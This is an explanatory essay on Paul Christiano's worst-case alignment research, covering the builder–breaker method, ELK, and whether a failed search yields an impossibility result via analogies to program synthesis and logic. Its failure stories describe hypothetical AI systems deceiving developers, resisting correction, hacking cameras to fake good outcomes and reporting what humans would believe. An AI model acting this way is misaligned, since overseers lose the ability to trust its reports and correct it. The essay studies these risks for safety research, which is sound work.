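# Does worst-case alignment research pay off whether it finds a solution or an impossibility?

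## What worst-case alignment research is and how the search proceeds

Worst-case alignment research is a branch of theoretical AI safety. It seeks an AI training method for which nobody can tell a plausible story of serious misalignment, however the unknown facts about future systems turn out. Its main proponent is Paul Christiano, a theorist who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. Christiano argues that the search is a good bet partly because a failed search should show why no such method exists. Critics answer that researchers could search for years and find neither a method nor an explanation.

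In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano called an AI system aligned if it is trying to do what its users want, and misaligned otherwise. Misalignment in this sense can be mild or severe. Worst-case research focuses on a severe form that Christiano calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives its developers and resists their attempts to correct it.

Most techniques for avoiding egregious misalignment depend on uncertain facts about neural networks, such as what they learn, how they behave in unfamiliar situations and how both change as the networks grow. A researcher who wants a method that usually works can test it on today's models and bet that the results will carry over, but a worst-case researcher won't make that bet. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ARC's first technical report. A method that works on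 AI of roughly human ability may break down soon afterwards, before anyone has time to develop another. Any method that relies on people outsmarting the AI has this weakness, and clear warnings may come only when the danger is close.

This is a much higher bar, and Christiano grants that it may be an impossible one. He also thinks the work could be easier in some respects, because thinking of one way a method could fail takes less time than finding out how it behaves in practice, and researchers can use simple or extreme toy cases, since the method has to work in those too. This mainly saves time in rejecting methods, because one failure is enough to reject a method, but accepting one requires confidence about every plausible situation. Christiano replies that no current method is close to being accepted, so the quicker work of rejecting methods will continue for some time. At best, he hopes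 for a convincing argument for safety rather than a proof, backed by years of failed attempts to find a flaw in it and followed by a great deal of experiment and engineering.

A safe method must also be competitive, meaning it should require few extra resources and perform almost as well as the unsafe method it replaces. Without this condition, developers could solve the problem by not building powerful systems or by not using their most useful abilities. Christiano and his co-authors worry that if the unsafe method works very well, someone will use it despite the risk. They therefore compare every proposal with an "unaligned benchmark", the system a developer would train without considering alignment, and look for a safe version that needs only slightly more computation.

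### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues describe the search as a game with two roles, builder and breaker. The builder proposes a training method. The breaker responds with a failure story, which describes how that method could lead to misalignment or turn out to be uncompetitive and is consistent with what is known. One person can play both roles, and much of Christiano's work consists of switching between them.

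A failure story can count even if it is improbable. If the breaker supposes that an AI reasons in some simple way, and nothing known about the world rules this out, the method has to cope with such an AI. The builder can ask the breaker for details, such as how the AI arrives at the harmful action and why training would produce this AI rather than a better-behaved one that scores just as well. Sometimes the added details contradict each other or known facts, and the breaker has to start again. If the story holds up, it is a counterexample, and the builder needs a new method. By itself, a counterexample shows only that the method it was made for fails.

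The builder and breaker usually leave out details they believe they could fill in, as mathematicians do with steps in a proof. If a story turns out to be hard to make precise, that suggests someone's intuition is wrong. Builders tend to start with a loose idea that covers many possible methods, and the breaker tries to defeat all of them together. If that is too hard, the builder makes the idea more specific, which gives the breaker more to attack.

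### Three rounds of the search

Christiano illustrated the process in 2021 with three proposals from his own research. The first uses human feedback. An AI observes the world through cameras and controls some machinery. One model learns to predict what the cameras will show after a series of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and another model learns to predict the ratings. The AI then searches for the plan whose predicted video would get the highest rating.

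When the predictive model captures more about the world than the raters understand, some plans may gain influence through steps that are obvious from the model's predictions but invisible to a person watching a video. In Christiano's example, an AI chooses configuration settings with a security flaw no human can recognise, and sends an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker to help it take control of the cameras. A fabricated scene can look better than any achievable future, so a search for the highest rating selects the fabrication. Christiano thought this kind of failure was fairly likely eventually, though far from certain and perhaps a long way off, but the game only requires the story to be plausible.

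The next proposal, iterated amplification, keeps the human judge but adds AI assistants trained to point out consequences of a plan that the judge would have missed. To keep the assistants trustworthy, developers train them only on tasks that can be broken into smaller and smaller subtasks until a person can check the smallest ones directly. Debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, relies on breaking down hard questions in a similar way. Christiano intended his failure story to apply to all proposals of this kind.

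It depends on knowledge that nobody can break into smaller parts. Suppose the AI learns how the physical world works by watching many videos. It is trained by gradient descent, the standard procedure, which adjusts a model's internal numbers step by step to improve its predictions. The resulting model predicts both what the cameras will show and what happens off screen, such as what code is running on a computer across the room. The only justification for the model may be that it fits the data better than the alternatives did. Finding it took far more computation than the trained AI can do when it answers a question, and there were too many intermediate results to store. The assistants therefore have no series of small steps to retrace for the judge. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that could also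 explain why a protein folds as it does. The second system might well take much more computation to train.

Researchers call such knowledge inaccessible information, which *Introduction to inaccessible information* defines as, roughly, anything a model knows that an outsider cannot reliably learn. If developers refuse to use the physical model, they lose valuable predictions and their system is uncompetitive. If they use it, the AI may find a plan in which computers outside the camera's view end up hacking the camera, and the judge faces the same problem as with human feedback.

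Imitative generalisation tries to get the knowledge to the judge in a different way. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* starts from the requirement that the overseer have access to everything the model knows, because otherwise the model could suggest plans that look good and do serious harm. The proposal keeps the human judge, and may keep the assistants too. It changes what training searches for. Ordinary gradient descent looks through models that no person can read. Here the search runs over descriptions of the world that a person could understand and use, and it looks for one that the person finds believable and that lets the person predict the data. If *z* is a candidate description, the quantity to maximise is roughly

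log P(*z*) + log P(data | *z*),

where P(*z*) is how probable the person finds the description, and P(data | *z*) is the probability that the person would give to the observed data when relying on it. The hope is that someone equipped with the winning description could predict the video and also tell whether an intruder has hacked the camera.

The breaker's case is a world whose best description is written in terms of atoms. Suppose there is an easy way to read the recorded video from the atoms of the computer storing it. A description of the atoms, together with that reading procedure, predicts the data without mentioning people, cameras or break-ins. The judge, however, needs a statement *h* that specifies which arrangements of atoms amount to a person or a hacked camera. Adding *h* doesn't improve the second term, because the data were already predictable. It changes the first term by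 log P(*h* | *z*), which is zero at best and negative whenever the person has any doubt about *h*. Maximising the total therefore favours leaving *h* out.

Christiano then found a contradiction in his own story. A computer cannot simulate the world atom by atom when it is part of that world. But a weaker version of the story survives. An AI has to treat some parts of the world in a rough, high-level way, but its concepts could still be lower-level than human ones, or simply alien, leaving the same gap. Christiano concluded that the failure could probably happen, and went back to improving or replacing the method. He claimed only to have broken the most obvious versions of imitative generalisation, which at that stage was a loose family of methods with many possible repairs.

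### Eliciting latent knowledge

In each round, the AI's predictions rely on a fact that the human judge lacks. ARC made this gap a separate research problem called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to report the information it has, including information its human judges cannot check. ARC summarizes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

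The report's example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The machinery is too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI searches for plans and picks one whose predicted camera image looks good. Some plans keep the diamond safe. In others, a thief takes it and tampers with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. The two outcomes look the same to the owner. But if the AI correctly predicts the false image because it predicts the tampering, information about the tampering must be somewhere in its computation. The owner wants to ask the AI whether the diamond is still in the room and get an honest answer.

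A solution to ELK is a way of training the model to answer such questions. The modified model must take about as much computation to train and run as the original and do its original job about as well. It must not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge and consider only clear cases. To win a round, the breaker has to argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong.

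The simplest proposal is to add a component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in words. Developers train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the right answer, and hope that it stays honest in harder ones. The breaker's counterexample supposes that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of linked variables with probabilities attached. Training could then produce either of two reporters. The "direct translator" translates what the predictor has worked out about the diamond into human terms. The "human simulator" answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. People are always right on the training examples, so the two reporters give the same answers and get the same scores. Any mistake in the human labels would favor the simulator, which copies the mistake. If a thief tampers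 with the camera in a way no person could detect, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that nothing is wrong.

Nobody can predict which reporter the training would produce, and under worst-case rules that is enough to reject the proposal. Using amplification and imitative generalisation to produce better training answers does not solve this problem. Christiano and his co-authors assume that every other difficulty with those methods has been solved, and still find that the AI may rely on concepts that even the best-assisted human lacks.

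### What the rules allow when every method fails

If a fully specified method ever survived all attempts to break it, Christiano would implement it and see how it works in practice. He expects that, more often, every method he has will look doomed in the worst case. He then tries to invent another, using the failure stories to work out what it must handle. Imitative generalisation began this way, as an attempt to reach the knowledge that amplification could not.

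When Christiano can't think of a new method, he returns to the stories and adds detail, looking for a hidden inconsistency like the one in the story about the atoms. The detail may show that a story depends on a feature of the world that one could reasonably rule out. He then adds an assumption that he thinks would make alignment possible and discards the stories that violate it. His example is the "strategy-stealing" assumption, which holds roughly that for any strategy an AI could use to gain influence for its own ends, people could use a comparable one, with AI help, to gain influence for theirs. Each such assumption narrows the worst case that a surviving method covers, because the method now relies on the assumption being true.

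If the stories hold up and no new method appears, Christiano tries to unify the stories into a general account of why alignment could be impossible. He counts such an account as a second kind of victory.

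## The argument that the search pays off either way

Christiano expects a failed search to be informative because of how he thinks theoretical problems usually turn out. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, the transcript of an August 2019 interview, contains an early version of this reasoning. When asked why he was more hopeful than most people who work on alignment, he said in part that problems tend to be fairly easy if they can be solved at all, especially problems that make sense on paper.

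To explain, he imagined generating algorithm problems at random. Many would be impossible. Of the possible ones, many would take a year of effort to solve, and many of the rest would take ten or a hundred years. He thought it was rare for a problem to be solvable but take a huge amount of work.

He used "soluble" unusually broadly, to describe any problem that is not provably impossible, whether or not humanity ever solves it. Every problem is then either soluble or provably impossible by definition, so only his time estimates give the claim substance. He estimated how long it takes to find solutions, but didn't say how long it usually takes to prove that a problem is impossible. He did say that few clean problems still look really hard after society has worked on them for ten years.

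One exception he gave was factoring, the problem of splitting a number into primes. Researchers have worked on it for a very long time and found slightly better methods. They still have no fast method for ordinary computers and no proof that none exists, so even a perfectly precise problem can remain unresolved.

Christiano was talking mainly about clean problems, which have short and exact statements. He thought a messier problem is sometimes less likely to be impossible but more likely to need a lot of work. When Robert Long, one of the interviewers, asked whether AI safety problems are similar enough for the comparison to hold, Christiano didn't claim to know. He saw a reasonable chance that alignment is not that hard. If it is really hard, he thought the more likely reason is that every clean version of it is impossible. He put the chance of solving the problem on paper in advance at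 a third or more. By his account, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who are much more pessimistic about alignment, would put it close to zero.

Bergal (2019), another of the interviewers, summarised his view a month later as the claim that many theoretical problems are either solvable within 100 years or provably impossible. The summary leaves out the difference between clean and messy problems, and readers could easily take it as a promise of an answer by a fixed date.

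Elsewhere in the interview, Christiano said that if alignment turned out to be impossible for systems like today's, his reaction would depend on what exactly someone had shown. He wouldn't be very alarmed to learn that no method works perfectly for arbitrarily sophisticated AI, because people might still succeed almost all the time. It would be much worse to learn that no method works at all. Even then, a convincing argument would help, because developers who had hoped to get by on trial and error would know that they were going to fail. He also expected that trying the obvious approach would show him why it failed and which parts of the problem were difficult.

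### The 2021 version

In 2019 Christiano made these remarks separately, to explain why he was hopeful. Two years later, when he described his research method, he used similar ideas to argue that the search itself was a good bet. He guessed there was a 25–50% chance of finding a method that seems to work in the worst case, which was high enough for him to gamble on. If researchers didn't find one, he thought they would still probably identify some "hard cases", simple situations in which egregious misalignment feels inevitable.

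He called a hard case, with some account of what causes the misalignment in it, a "consolation prize". Such a case is more than a counterexample because it causes problems for every method anyone has thought of, but it falls short of an impossibility result because someone may yet think of a method that copes with it. His second "victory condition", a general account of why alignment could be impossible, is more ambitious. He hoped to learn from it what extra assumptions about the world any workable approach would have to make.

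His main reason for expecting one of these results was the record of theoretical research. He wrote that for some class of problems, it is surprisingly often possible either to find a solution or to understand clearly why you can't. He didn't know how to define the class, but he thought it included almost all of mathematics and theoretical computer science. Aligning real AI systems seemed like a messy practical problem to him, but the worst-case version seemed more like a theory problem. He saw something similar in engineering, where people given enough time either learn how to improve an engine or a rocket, or learn what limits make further improvement hard.

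He allowed that worst-case alignment might be an exception, as hard as P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. He thought such difficulty was rare. Even then, he argued, the work would not be worthless, because research on P versus NP has at least shown why a proof is so hard to find.

Christiano also used this reasoning to support his hope that a method exists. If impossible problems usually reveal why they are impossible, and he has seen no good reason why alignment should be, then he can be a little more optimistic. How much more depends on whether such a reason would have turned up by now. Suppose someone starts out thinking that a method is as likely to exist as not, and that if none exists, there is a probability *q* that researchers would already have found out why. When they have found no such reason, the probability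 that a method exists becomes

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5(1 − *q*)) = 1 / (2 − *q*).

If *q* is 0.5, the probability rises from 50% to about 67%. If *q* is 0.1, it rises only to about 53%. Christiano noted that very few people were taking his approach in 2021, which suggests that *q* is low. He claimed only a small increase in optimism, which seems about right.

### Four premises

Christiano didn't lay the argument out in steps, but it can be rebuilt from four premises:

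1. Worst-case alignment behaves like a problem in theoretical computer science or mathematics.
2. Problems of that kind usually end in a solution or in a clear picture of why there is none.
3. Such a picture is worth having.
4. The solution or the picture arrives soon enough to matter.

If all four are true, a researcher can expect something useful from the search whether or not a worst-case method exists.

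Christiano compares alignment with other theory problems, but he also points out the comparison's main weakness. He calls the statement of the alignment problem "incredibly imprecise", because nobody has said exactly what makes a failure story plausible or what a method may assume about the world. He considered this a big reason to be more sceptical about alignment than about other theory problems. He replied that full precision is probably not what makes theory problems soluble, and that researchers seem to be moving towards a precise problem. Both replies are based on his impressions of the problem. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, has objected that a problem stated this loosely may never be shown impossible.

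The claim that theory problems usually get settled appears in both the 2019 and 2021 versions. Christiano bases it on his experience of the field he trained in and gives no count of solved and unsolved problems. He also says that academics typically choose problems they think they can make progress on. If so, their success rate may be a poor guide to a problem that people chose because it is important.

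He also says explicitly that a picture of why alignment fails would be valuable. He mostly asserted this in 2021, but he had explained it more fully in 2019, when he said it could help persuade developers that trial and error won't work. That benefit depends on the argument convincing people outside the small group that produced it.

Christiano leaves the premise about timing implicit. When he described his method in 2021, he set no date by which the search should produce a result, and in 2019 he treated problems that take a hundred years as an ordinary part of theoretical research. A century is probably too long for alignment research. When Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked him in December 2021 how soon AI would transform human work, Christiano gave a 5–10% chance within ten years, perhaps 25% within twenty and perhaps 50% within forty. By those estimates, a result that took ten years would very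 probably come before the transformation, but one that took forty would have only an even chance. He also expected human labour to become obsolete within about one to five years after AI had doubled people's productivity, which leaves little time to use a late discovery.

### The restatements of December 2021

In the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues apply the either-way argument to a narrower problem. They hope that the game between builder and breaker will produce a solution to ELK that appears to work on paper. If it doesn't, they hope it will produce a test case that defeats every algorithm they can think of and undermines their intuition that ELK ought to be possible. Such a test case would be a hard case in the earlier sense, because it would give researchers a reason to stop expecting a solution without ruling one out.

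Christiano and his co-authors were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would have made significant progress towards either a solution to ELK or a clear sense of why the problem is hard. This forecast is cautious, because researchers can make progress without reaching a solution, and can understand why a problem is hard without knowing whether it is impossible. Christiano gave only a 25% chance that, within a year, they would make major progress that changed the overall picture, and perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to ELK is possible at all. His co-authors held different views.

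The report also gives reasons to value the research even if nobody finds a worst-case solution. If experimenters know how the best training methods could break down, they can work out what to measure. Theorists can also prepare a range of other methods to try if the existing ones start to fail, and can work out how far to trust techniques such as debate. Researchers would get some of these benefits even if the search stalled. This strengthens the case for the work, but it is separate from the either-way argument, because someone could accept it while doubting that the search will ever find either a solution or an impossibility.

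In his interview with Filan, Christiano was more hopeful about finding a method and said less about the value of failing. He expected the search to end with an algorithm that nobody could break, and put the chance of a good algorithm for something like deep learning at about 50-50. He said other researchers thought this extremely unlikely and expected him to work for years without progress until he gave up. One of his main uncertainties was whether a good algorithm on paper was possible or the whole idea was a "pipe dream." In the second case, he said, people would have to settle for something that works in practice, and he didn't describe that outcome as a victory.

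He said he expected to know by the end of 2022 whether the theory was making progress, and to wind it down if it wasn't. This limits the time wasted on a stalled search, but a researcher who stops for this reason may still not know whether a method exists.

### A guarantee or a good chance

The either-way argument has a strong reading and a weak one. On the strong reading, the search is certain to end in a method or an impossibility result, so it is certain to pay off. Logic alone doesn't guarantee this, because although a worst-case method either exists or doesn't, researchers might never find out which.

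Christiano made only the weaker claim that, if no worst-case method exists, there was "a good chance" of being able to say something about why. He called feasibility one of his biggest concerns about his research method. He said his 50% estimate that the task is possible came from a "soup of optimistic intuitions", and he thought it would be crazy to be confident on that basis. In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he had warned that his numbers were made up and that he would give different ones if asked again.

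One of his 2021 estimates is hard to reconcile even with the weak reading. He saw a good chance, perhaps 50%, that no big theoretical insights are coming and only empirical work matters, and he gave this as a reason to do theoretical and experimental work in parallel. A worst-case method would surely be a big theoretical insight, and so would a general account of why no method exists. If 50% of the probability goes to outcomes with no big insight and another 25–50% goes to finding a method, at most 25% remains for a search that finds no method but still produces a big insight.

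Yet Christiano also thought that a failed search was likely to identify hard cases. If the chance of finding a method is 25%, the search fails 75% of the time, and at most a third of those failures could produce a big insight. If the chance is 50%, none of the failures could produce one. His estimates are rough, and he may have meant only new methods when he wrote about big insights. If he meant more than that, the two statements are consistent only if most hard cases fall short of a big insight, and then a failed search would usually bring a fairly small benefit.

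## When a search by counterexample is guaranteed to end

Computer scientists have worked out conditions under which a search with the same structure as Christiano's must end in a method or an impossibility result, though Christiano never claimed that his must. Their results concern exactly defined problems, so applying them to alignment requires assuming for now that everyone agrees on which worlds are plausible.

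The goal then has a simple logical form:

there is a method *A* such that, for every plausible world *w*, *A* is safe in *w*.

A "world" here is one way the unknown facts could turn out, and "safe" means neither egregiously misaligned nor uncompetitive. The opposite statement is:

for every method *A*, there is a plausible world *w* in which *A* is not safe.

An impossibility result has to establish this second statement. Each method may fail in a different world, so worst-case alignment could be impossible even if nobody ever found one world where every method fails.

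### The counterexample loop

In a comment on *My research methodology*, the post in which Christiano described his approach in 2021, a reader wrote the goal in this form and compared the game between builder and breaker to a known family of algorithms. They work as follows:

1. Choose any method *A* and start an empty list of worlds.
2. Look for a world in which *A* fails. If there is none, *A* is a solution. If there is one, add it to the list.
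3. Look for a method that is safe in every world on the list, and make it the new *A*.
4. Go back to step 2.

The loop splits a hard question into easier ones. Step 2 searches through the worlds but involves only one method, while step 3 searches through the methods but tests them against only a short list of worlds.

The comment doesn't cover the case where step 3 has no answer. If no method is safe in every world on the list, then no method is safe in every plausible world, and the loop can stop with a proof of impossibility.

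Computer scientists call the loop counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS. They developed it for program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program to meet a given specification. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, trace it to sketching, a technique in which a programmer supplies a partial program, the sketch, and a complete reference program that shows how the result should behave. The system's synthesiser proposes a way to complete the sketch, and its verifier looks for a case in which the completed program breaks the specification.

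*Recursive Program Synthesis from Sketches and Mixed-Quantifier Properties* (2026) presents a newer algorithm that extracts more information from each counterexample. It turns the counterexample into a constraint on how a program may be written, which can exclude many programs at once. Breakers in alignment research do something similar when they try to defeat a whole family of methods with one story. The algorithm reports that there is no solution once it has no candidates left. It may also return a program that it has neither refuted nor proved correct, leaving the user to attempt a proof by hand.

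Jha and Seshia distinguish between two questions that a synthesiser can put to a verifier. The first is whether the program is correct, and the verifier must answer yes or give a counterexample. The second is only whether the verifier can find a counterexample, and failing to find one doesn't prove the program correct. A human breaker looking for failure stories can usually answer only the second question. Builders have the same problem in step 3, because failing to think of a method doesn't show that none exists.

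### Finite and infinite searches

If steps 2 and 3 always give the right answer in finite time and the number of methods is finite, the loop must end. Each counterexample rules out at least the current method, since the next one must also be safe in the new world. With *N* methods, there can be at most *N* counterexamples.

The loop must also end if the number of worlds is finite. The current method is safe in every world on the list, so any counterexample must be a new world. With *M* worlds, the list is complete after at most *M* additions. A method that is safe in all of them is a solution, and if no such method exists, the problem is impossible.

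Jha and Seshia (2014), in *Are There Good Mistakes?*, describe the same contrast for programs. CEGIS is sure to end with the correct program if the set of candidates is finite and contains that program, but it "may or may not terminate" if the set is infinite.

A finite search can still be very long. In their 2015 paper, Jha and Seshia show that, for the hardest program in a finite set, CEGIS needs at least as many counterexamples as the set's teaching dimension, which is the number of examples a helpful teacher would need to single out the program that is hardest to identify. For some sets, this is only one less than the number of programs. Suppose each program answers "yes" to exactly one of 1,000 inputs, except for one that never answers "yes". To show that the correct program is the exception, the teacher has to go through all 1,000 inputs. Only finitely many training programs fit on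 any given computer, so worst-case alignment may be a finite search, strictly speaking, but there are far too many of them for the guarantee to be useful.

Some searches over infinitely many candidates, however, need at most one counterexample. In an example from Jha and Seshia, the task is to identify a set of strings, and the candidates are the set of all strings and every set that leaves out exactly one. The learner first guesses the set of all strings. If the verifier returns a counterexample, it must be the missing string, so the learner's second guess is correct.

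Jha and Seshia also asked whether better counterexamples would help, comparing a verifier that returns any counterexample with one that always returns the smallest. The two versions of the loop could solve exactly the same problems. By analogy, a breaker who always finds the simplest failure story might speed up the search, but there is no reason to expect it to make an endless search finite.

*EFSMT* (2013) gives an example of an endless search for something that doesn't exist. The task is to find the smallest positive real number in the range from 0 to 10. One solver proposes 2, and another finds the counterexample 1. The next proposal is 1/2, with counterexample 1/4, and then 1/8, with counterexample 1/16. Each counterexample narrows the range in which the answer could lie, but the range never becomes empty, so the solvers never establish that there is no answer.

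The paper solves this by allowing only values of *x* with limited precision, such as multiples of 1/64. There are finitely many of these, so the solvers can reject them one by one, but the conclusion then covers only those values. Alignment researchers could also guarantee that their search ends by considering only a small class of methods, but they would learn nothing about methods outside that class.

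### Two problems with the same counterexamples

Two simple problems show how little a long run of counterexamples may prove.

- **Problem 1:** find a natural number *x* that is at least as large as every natural number *y*.
- **Problem 2:** find an integer *x* that is either negative or at least as large as every natural number *y*.

Suppose the builder always tries the smallest non-negative candidate that the breaker hasn't ruled out. In both problems, the builder starts with 0 and the breaker replies with 1. The builder then tries 1 and the breaker replies with 2. After a thousand rounds, the builder has tried 0 through 999 and the breaker has replied with 1 through 1,000.

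Problem 1 is impossible, because *x* + 1 is always larger than *x*. Problem 2 has an easy solution, −1. But the guesses and counterexamples are the same for both problems, so nobody could tell from them which one the builder was working on, even after another million rounds.

A builder who tried candidates in a different order, such as 0, −1, 1, −2 and so on, would solve Problem 2 on the second attempt. In general, if a solution exists, the search will end as long as the builder eventually reaches every candidate and the breaker can recognise a solution. No order helps with Problem 1. Even with a good order, a long run of failures doesn't prove that a problem is impossible, because the solution could come later.

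Alignment researchers have no way of ordering methods that guarantees they will eventually try every one. They usually design the next method to fix the failures of the last, which is sensible but can lead them in the wrong direction. In Problem 2, for example, every counterexample is a reason to try a larger number, never a negative one.

Problem 1 also shows that a problem can be impossible without having a hard case, since no single *y* defeats every candidate. If *y* is 1,000, it defeats everything from 0 to 999, but not 1,000 or anything larger. Using a longer list of values for *y* doesn't help, because no number on the list defeats the largest one.

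The same thing can happen in program synthesis. Suppose each candidate program outputs a fixed whole number whatever its input, and the specification requires that number to be larger than every possible whole-number input. After any finite number of tests, a program that outputs one more than the largest test input passes them all. CEGIS can therefore keep finding new candidates forever, even though the problem has no solution.

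### A rule that defeats every method

Proving that Problem 1 is impossible requires a rule that gives a counterexample for every candidate *x*, such as *y* = *x* + 1. Proving that alignment is impossible would require a rule *g* that assigns a world *g*(*A*) to every method *A*, and an argument that *A* fails in that world.

The loop produces only individual values of such a rule. After seeing the counterexamples 1, 2 and 3, a person might guess that *y* = *x* + 1 always works, but they would make the same guess in Problem 2. They would discover the difference only when they tried to prove the guess. In Problem 2, the rule fails for negative *x*, which also reveals the solution.

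Nancy Lynch's *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing* (1989) describes a problem that no method can always solve. Three computers each start with a 0 or a 1 and exchange messages to agree on a single value. One of them may be faulty and send any messages at all. The two working computers must still agree, and if they start with the same value, they must settle on that value.

The proof runs any proposed method on six computers joined in a ring, in the order *p*₀, *q*₀, *r*₀, *p*₁, *q*₁, *r*₁. The first three start with 0 and the others with 1. *p*₀ and *q*₀ receive the same messages as they would in a three-computer system where both start with 0 and *r* is faulty, so the method must make them choose 0. For the same reason, *q*₁ and *r*₁ must choose 1. But *r*₁ and *p*₀ are also neighbours, and they receive the same messages as they would in a three-computer system where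 *q* is faulty. They must therefore choose the same value, but *r*₁ has chosen 1 and *p*₀ has chosen 0. Every method must therefore fail in at least one of these three-computer systems, and the proof shows how to construct all three by running the method, without knowing anything else about it.

Sometimes a finite list of counterexamples is enough to rule out infinitely many programs. *Proving Unrealizability for Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (Hu, Breck and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of writing a program that returns the larger of *x* and *y* using only *x*, *y*, 0, 1 and addition. All such programs compute something of the form *ax* + *by* + *c*. The input (0, 0) requires *c* to be 0, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) then require *a* and *b* to be 1. That leaves only *x* + *y*, which returns 2 for the input (1, 1) instead of 1, so these four inputs rule out every program.

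A synthesiser that tries programs one at a time would never detect this. Hu and colleagues built a separate tool to check whether any program could pass the current tests. It proved 59 of 132 benchmark problems impossible, and existing synthesisers had timed out on all 59. *Exact and Approximate Methods for Proving Unrealizability of Syntax-Guided Synthesis Problems* (Hu, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2020) raised the number to 70 with a second tool. So even when the candidates and the goal are completely precise, proving impossibility takes special techniques, which often fail. These techniques also rely on finding a finite list of inputs that no program handles correctly in full, and some impossible problems, such as the earlier one about constant outputs, have no such list.

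Another approach is to let the counterexamples be expressions instead of particular numbers. *An Instantiation-Based Approach for Solving Quantified Linear Arithmetic* (2015) gives a condition under which a loop of this kind must end even though there are infinitely many numbers to consider. Roughly, the loop must draw its counterexamples from a fixed finite list and never repeat one. If the list contains *x* + 1, that entry alone settles Problem 1. This works because linear arithmetic is simple enough for someone to prove in advance that a finite list is enough, but nobody has shown anything similar for alignment.

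Some people have tried informally to find a rule that defeats a large class of alignment methods. In another comment on *My research methodology*, a reader called Ofer proposed a failure story for every method that relies on helper models. Ofer supposes that any model useful enough to help build or check safe AI at a competitive cost is too complex for people to trust without help from another model. If so, every method in this class would at some point train a dangerous helper before there was a trustworthy one to catch it. Ofer supports the supposition mainly by analogy with evolution, which seems to have produced no creature on the way from the first mammal to humans that was both useful enough and simple enough. The analogy is weak evidence about machine learning, but the proposal has the logical form that an impossibility result needs.

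### Searching for a proof and a disproof together

Since the loop may never show that a problem is impossible, researchers can search for a proof of impossibility while searching for a solution. For a precisely stated problem, a computer could do this by going through every possible proof from an agreed set of axioms, starting with the shortest, and stopping when it found a proof either that a solution exists or that none does.

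The logician Emil Post explained in 1944 when a two-sided search must end. A set is semi-decidable if some procedure eventually confirms every member, though it may run forever on a non-member. If a second procedure eventually confirms every non-member, a computer can alternate steps of the two procedures, and one of them will eventually settle any given case.

In program synthesis, impossibility is usually harder to confirm than solvability. If a computer can check any candidate program, it can confirm that a problem is solvable by trying candidates one after another until one works. But as Hu and colleagues note, no procedure can decide in general whether a synthesis problem has a solution. Where candidates can be checked but solvability is undecidable, Post's result implies that no procedure can confirm impossibility for every problem that has no solution. If one could, the two-sided search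 would always give an answer.

A search through proofs must end if the axioms can prove or disprove the statement. Statements that the axioms can neither prove nor disprove are called independent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that every consistent set of axioms has independent statements if it covers basic arithmetic and a computer could list the axioms. One example is the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that if the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, they can neither disprove the hypothesis nor prove it, so a search for a proof or disproof from those axioms would never end.

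Independence could affect the worst-case goal in two ways. First, a method might be safe even though nobody can prove it. If a computer could check each world separately, any world where the method failed would disprove the claim that it is safe, so if that claim were independent of the axioms, it would have to be true. Second, the axioms might not settle whether any safe method exists, and then there is no such easy inference. Mathematicians sometimes respond to independence by adding an axiom, much as Christiano adds an assumption about the world.

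Independence is probably the smaller worry, because a search that must end can still take far too long. No computer program can calculate, for every statement of arithmetic, provable or not, a maximum length for its shortest proof if it has one. If a program could, a computer could determine whether any given statement is provable by checking every proof up to that length. Work by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in 1936 implies that no procedure can do this for every statement.

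A procedure that is guaranteed to settle every question can still take so long that the guarantee is of very little use for a problem with a deadline. Problems 1 and 2 involve only addition and the order of the numbers. In 1929, Mojżesz Presburger showed that a procedure exists that settles every statement of this kind. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that any such procedure must sometimes take at least about 2^(2^(*cn*)) steps for a statement of length *n*, where *c* is a fixed positive number.

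### Alternating between the two directions

Human researchers don't go through every possible proof, so Post's guarantee doesn't apply to them. They can still work in both directions, and Lynch recommended this to people looking for impossibility proofs. She would first try to show that solving the new problem would also solve one already known to be impossible. If that failed, she would consult her intuition, although it had been wrong about half the time. Then she and her colleagues would alternate between looking for an algorithm and trying to prove that none existed, switching whenever they got stuck.

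Her practical reason was that someone who works only on an impossibility proof may be trying to prove something false. Failure in one direction can also help in the other, because the reason one algorithm fails may apply to all algorithms, and the reason a proof fails may show what a successful algorithm would look like.

Lynch gives an example from her own work, in which *n* processes take turns using a resource and coordinate through one shared variable. She and her colleagues wanted to know how many values the variable needs so that no process waits forever. They had shown, under a technical assumption, that it needs at least *n*/2, and they tried to raise this bound to *n* because it seemed very unlikely that the processes could share the resource fairly without enough values for each to record its presence. By studying why their proofs kept failing, they found a complicated algorithm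 that needed only about *n*/2 values.

Christiano's approach also has two directions. When he runs out of methods, he looks for a general explanation of why none can work. After a reader of *My research methodology* quoted Lynch's advice in the comments, Christiano replied that if he had a method nobody could break, the game "kind of flips around", and researchers would try to explain why no failure story is possible.

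*How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, which draws on long conversations with Christiano, describes a faster alternation between activities such as proposing algorithms and looking for counterexamples. Its author often spends a day or two on one activity and would start to worry after about three days without switching. One step is to become "tentatively convinced" that a whole class of algorithms can't work.

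The author also looks for impossibility results in very simple models of ELK. In one, two cameras both show a diamond if the diamond is there (*d*) or if a single hack has affected them both (*h*). Each camera's image depends only on "*d* or *h*", so swapping *d* and *h* changes nothing, and no method could use this model to tell a real diamond from a hack. The author then returns to the realistic case to ask what structure the simple model left out, rather than concluding that ELK is impossible.

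## Whether a loosely stated problem can be shown impossible

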